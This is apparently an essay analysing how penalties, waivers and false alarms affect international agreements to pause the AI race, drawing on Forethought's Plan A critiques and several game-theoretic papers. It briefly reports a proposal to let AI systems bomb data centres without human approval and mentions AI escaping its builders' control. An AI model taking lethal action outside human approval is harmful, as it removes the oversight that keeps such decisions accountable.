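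*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, doubts that a government would go through with this. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the data centres, which would certainly do enormous harm to both countries, or it could keep them and race. To prevent the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

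Falling back on chip reserves might not help China compete. Each country would keep a reserve in proportion to its holdings before the agreement. According to Forethought, relying on these reserves would cut China's computing power from roughly half of America's to a tenth.

*five counterintuitive insights from plan a* concedes part of this and warns that the countries may not destroy distant data centres because they would lose more by doing so. Placing the data centres next to the rival is meant to solve this. A country could not defend one there, so it would destroy the chips itself to keep the rival from taking them. The country would then lose less by carrying out the penalty, but both countries would still prefer to keep their chips if they could trust a new agreement.

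Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. In the model, this raises f to nearly 1, and the penalty can no longer be waived because it has already been carried out. This works only if the two governments cannot jointly switch the systems off first.

A penalty that disables only the violator's chips needs less protection. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes an economy's security as its own AI capability minus a fixed fraction or multiple of its rival's. Suppose the fraction is 0.4. If the penalty reduces the violator's capability by 10 units, the other government gains 4, so K = −4, and it will not cancel the penalty for nothing. If the two bargain as equals, the violator has to pay 7, which is still more than the 4 it gained by violating the agreement. But K could be positive if the other government's firms depend on services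 that run on those chips.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model a milder version. Developers can promise one another to take safety precautions. If one breaks its promise, either a competitor or an outside institution slows its progress, though a competitor that does this also slows itself. They find that these promises lead to good outcomes with either kind of sanction throughout the short races they study.

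But none of the strategies in their model lets the violator and the punisher negotiate. In one of their cases, the punisher slows down by 0.3 for every 1 that the violator slows down. If these slowdowns translated directly into payoffs, a penalty of 10 would reduce the punisher's payoff by 3, and equal bargainers would settle on a payment of 3.5. In another case, both slow down equally, and the payment would be zero. With an outside institution, K would be about zero and the payment would be 5. The institution therefore both spares the punisher a loss and raises the amount the violator must pay to avoid the penalty.

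### Letting the other side catch up

The last penalty in the table, in which the violator stops while the other government advances, is the race version of penance. Gan's payoffs meet both of Farrell and Maskin's conditions for such a punishment. A country that waits while its rival advances to the end gets 0.6, and the rival gets 3.2, which is more than the 2.5 it gets from the pause. If the violator refuses to wait, the two countries race and the violator gets only 1.0.

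In this extreme form, the penalty lowers the violator's payoff by 1.9 and raises the other country's by 0.7. If the two had equal bargaining power, they would agree to cancel it in return for a payment of 1.3 from the violator, which is more than the 0.7 the violator gains from an undetected violation. A pause that lasts only until the other country has caught up would be a smaller version of the same penalty, but Gan's game does not allow it.

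This penalty adds a risk that the two governments may not fully take into account. In Gan's illustrative inputs, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both countries pause and 20 percent if one advances. The victim of a violation would catch up by doing what the agreement exists to prevent. Sharing the violator's research and chips could close the gap with less new development, though both countries would then have the more advanced system.

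### When the violator's lead is permanent

The most serious objection to treating a race agreement as a problem of renegotiation is that a violator might gain a decisive and irreversible lead, after which nobody could punish it. It could defend its data centres, ignore its debts and dictate the next agreement. Later penalties would then fail to deter the violation, whether or not anyone could revise them.

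The model can include it. Suppose a violation leads to a decisive lead, worth 50, with probability r. Otherwise the violator gains 4 and then loses 10 under a penalty that nobody can waive. The violation pays on average if

50r > 6(1 − r), or r > 11%.

Raising the penalty to 100 raises the threshold to 66 percent, but any fixed penalty fails to deter the violation once r is close enough to 1. With free waivers, the violation is profitable at every value of r.

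Gan's numbers are similarly sensitive. In Gan's example, an unanswered violation is worth 3.2, only moderately more than the pause. If it were worth more than about 3.9, the countries could not do enough monitoring to deter it, even at the start of the agreement and even if a detected violation always led to a race. With the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence, a country that still tried to violate the agreement would succeed 68 percent of the time.

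Forethought argues that a long pause makes a sudden lead more likely. Under Plan A, governments would stop improving AI software but continue to build data centres. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, Forethought estimates that AI could improve itself about 25 times faster than it would have without one, so a year's progress might take two weeks. Even a few days' delay in detecting a violation could then give the violator that lead. The violator could also copy its new models elsewhere before the other side destroyed its data centres, and so keep its lead despite the penalty.

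A lead is not always decisive, though. In one of Gan's simulations, the trailing country secretly advances through all 36 months of a pause and overtakes the leader's frozen position. The leader then restarts with far more research capacity and still reaches the most advanced stage first. The violation would be decisive only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, for example because the violator could use it as a weapon.

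Others deny that a decisive lead makes cheating attractive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) argues that AI powerful enough to defeat a superpower could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. The paper adds that a project to build such AI could provoke a war, and that success could end democracy at home. In its example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

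With these payoffs, G is −8, so cheating is unattractive even without a penalty, and waivers do no harm. A state would race only if it feared that the other was already racing. It would hold back as long as it thought the chance that the other would also hold back was above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman therefore rely on verification to reassure both sides. They also doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs if a state's survival were at stake, which agrees with the objection about permanent leads.

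The disagreement is about how governments would judge their own chances. A government that expects to keep control of its AI and avoid a war will see a large gain where Katzke and Futerman see a loss. Leaders may change during a long pause, so an agreement cannot safely assume that G will always be negative.

If G is large and the lead would be permanent, the agreement has to prevent or interrupt the violation, for instance with chips that block the computation. Penalties still matter for earlier steps, such as building a secret data centre or tampering with a monitor. At that stage, the two governments are still rough equals who expect to deal with each other again, and the ordinary calculation applies. Forgiving is also most tempting then, because the offence has not yet done much harm.

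### Penalties triggered by mistake

Making a penalty impossible to waive protects deterrence but removes a remedy for error. Suppose a sensor reports a violation that never happened, and both governments know the report is false. They lose 14 between them if they cannot cancel the penalty, and nothing if they can.

How much this matters depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose one violation would occur each year without deterrence. Suppose also that each violation would leave the other government worse off by 12, so that preventing it makes the two governments better off by 12 − 4 = 8 in total. Let a be the chance of a false alarm in a year. An unwaivable penalty is then worth having if 14a < 8, which can hold even when false alarms are frequent. If the penalty is ten times as large, as the destruction of most of an economy might be, the condition becomes 140a < 8, and a false alarm rate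 of 6 percent a year is too high.

The governments can reduce this loss by making only part of the penalty irreversible. With side payments, one seventh was enough for deterrence, and they would then lose 2 instead of 14 from a false alarm. If the machine detects only 80 percent of violations, the irreversible part has to rise to two sevenths, and the loss rises to 4. For example, an agreement might lock both countries' chips for fourteen months after a violation and let the governments negotiate an early release only after the first four. Physically destroying the chips would rule out an early release.

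False alarms are likely in a race agreement because the evidence may be hard to interpret. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, points out that radar can show both sides of a nuclear standoff whether missiles are in the air. A dangerous advance in AI would give no comparable signal, and governments might have to rely on a panel of experts who often disagree. The critique also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying the data centres. One of the plan's authors replied that transparency and the mutual threat would still improve on the present situation, and invited better ideas for governing it.

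Some alarms might be deliberate. A country whose economy relied less on AI chips could gain an advantage by claiming a violation as a pretext for triggering the destruction. In the model, K would be negative for that country.

The transfer penalty has the same weakness, because a government that successfully fakes evidence of a violation receives 10. If the penalty instead destroys value, a false accuser gains 3 when the accused can pay for a waiver and loses 4 when nobody can waive the penalty. The penalties that best resist renegotiation because the victim gains from them therefore most need independent evidence of a violation.

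An appeals body that could cancel mistaken penalties but not forgive real violations would not have to be very accurate to preserve deterrence. If it wrongly cleared 20 percent of real violators at no charge, a violator would still lose 8 on average. Deterrence would fail only if it cleared more than 60 percent of them.

The governments might use this body to obtain the waiver that the agreement denies them. After a real violation, both would gain by reporting that the sensor had failed. So the reviewers would need their own access to the data centres and the monitoring records, and the freedom to uphold a penalty that neither government wanted.

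A rule can be wrong even when the alarm is accurate. Suppose, in Han and colleagues' model, that ignoring precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast. If the risk of disaster is below about 33 percent, society does better when developers take the risk, so punishing them is harmful. Above about 78 percent, developers choose safety without being forced. Sanctions are useful only between those levels, and nobody knows the true risk in advance. Han and colleagues would therefore punish only developers who had promised to be safe.

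Governments in a race agreement have all made that promise, so they need another way to deal with a mistaken rule. An amendment can protect governments that act after the mistake is discovered, but not one that broke the rule the week before. To keep deterring real violators, the governments would have to either let that violator bear a penalty that everyone now considers undeserved or give the reviewers a narrow power to excuse conduct that was never dangerous.
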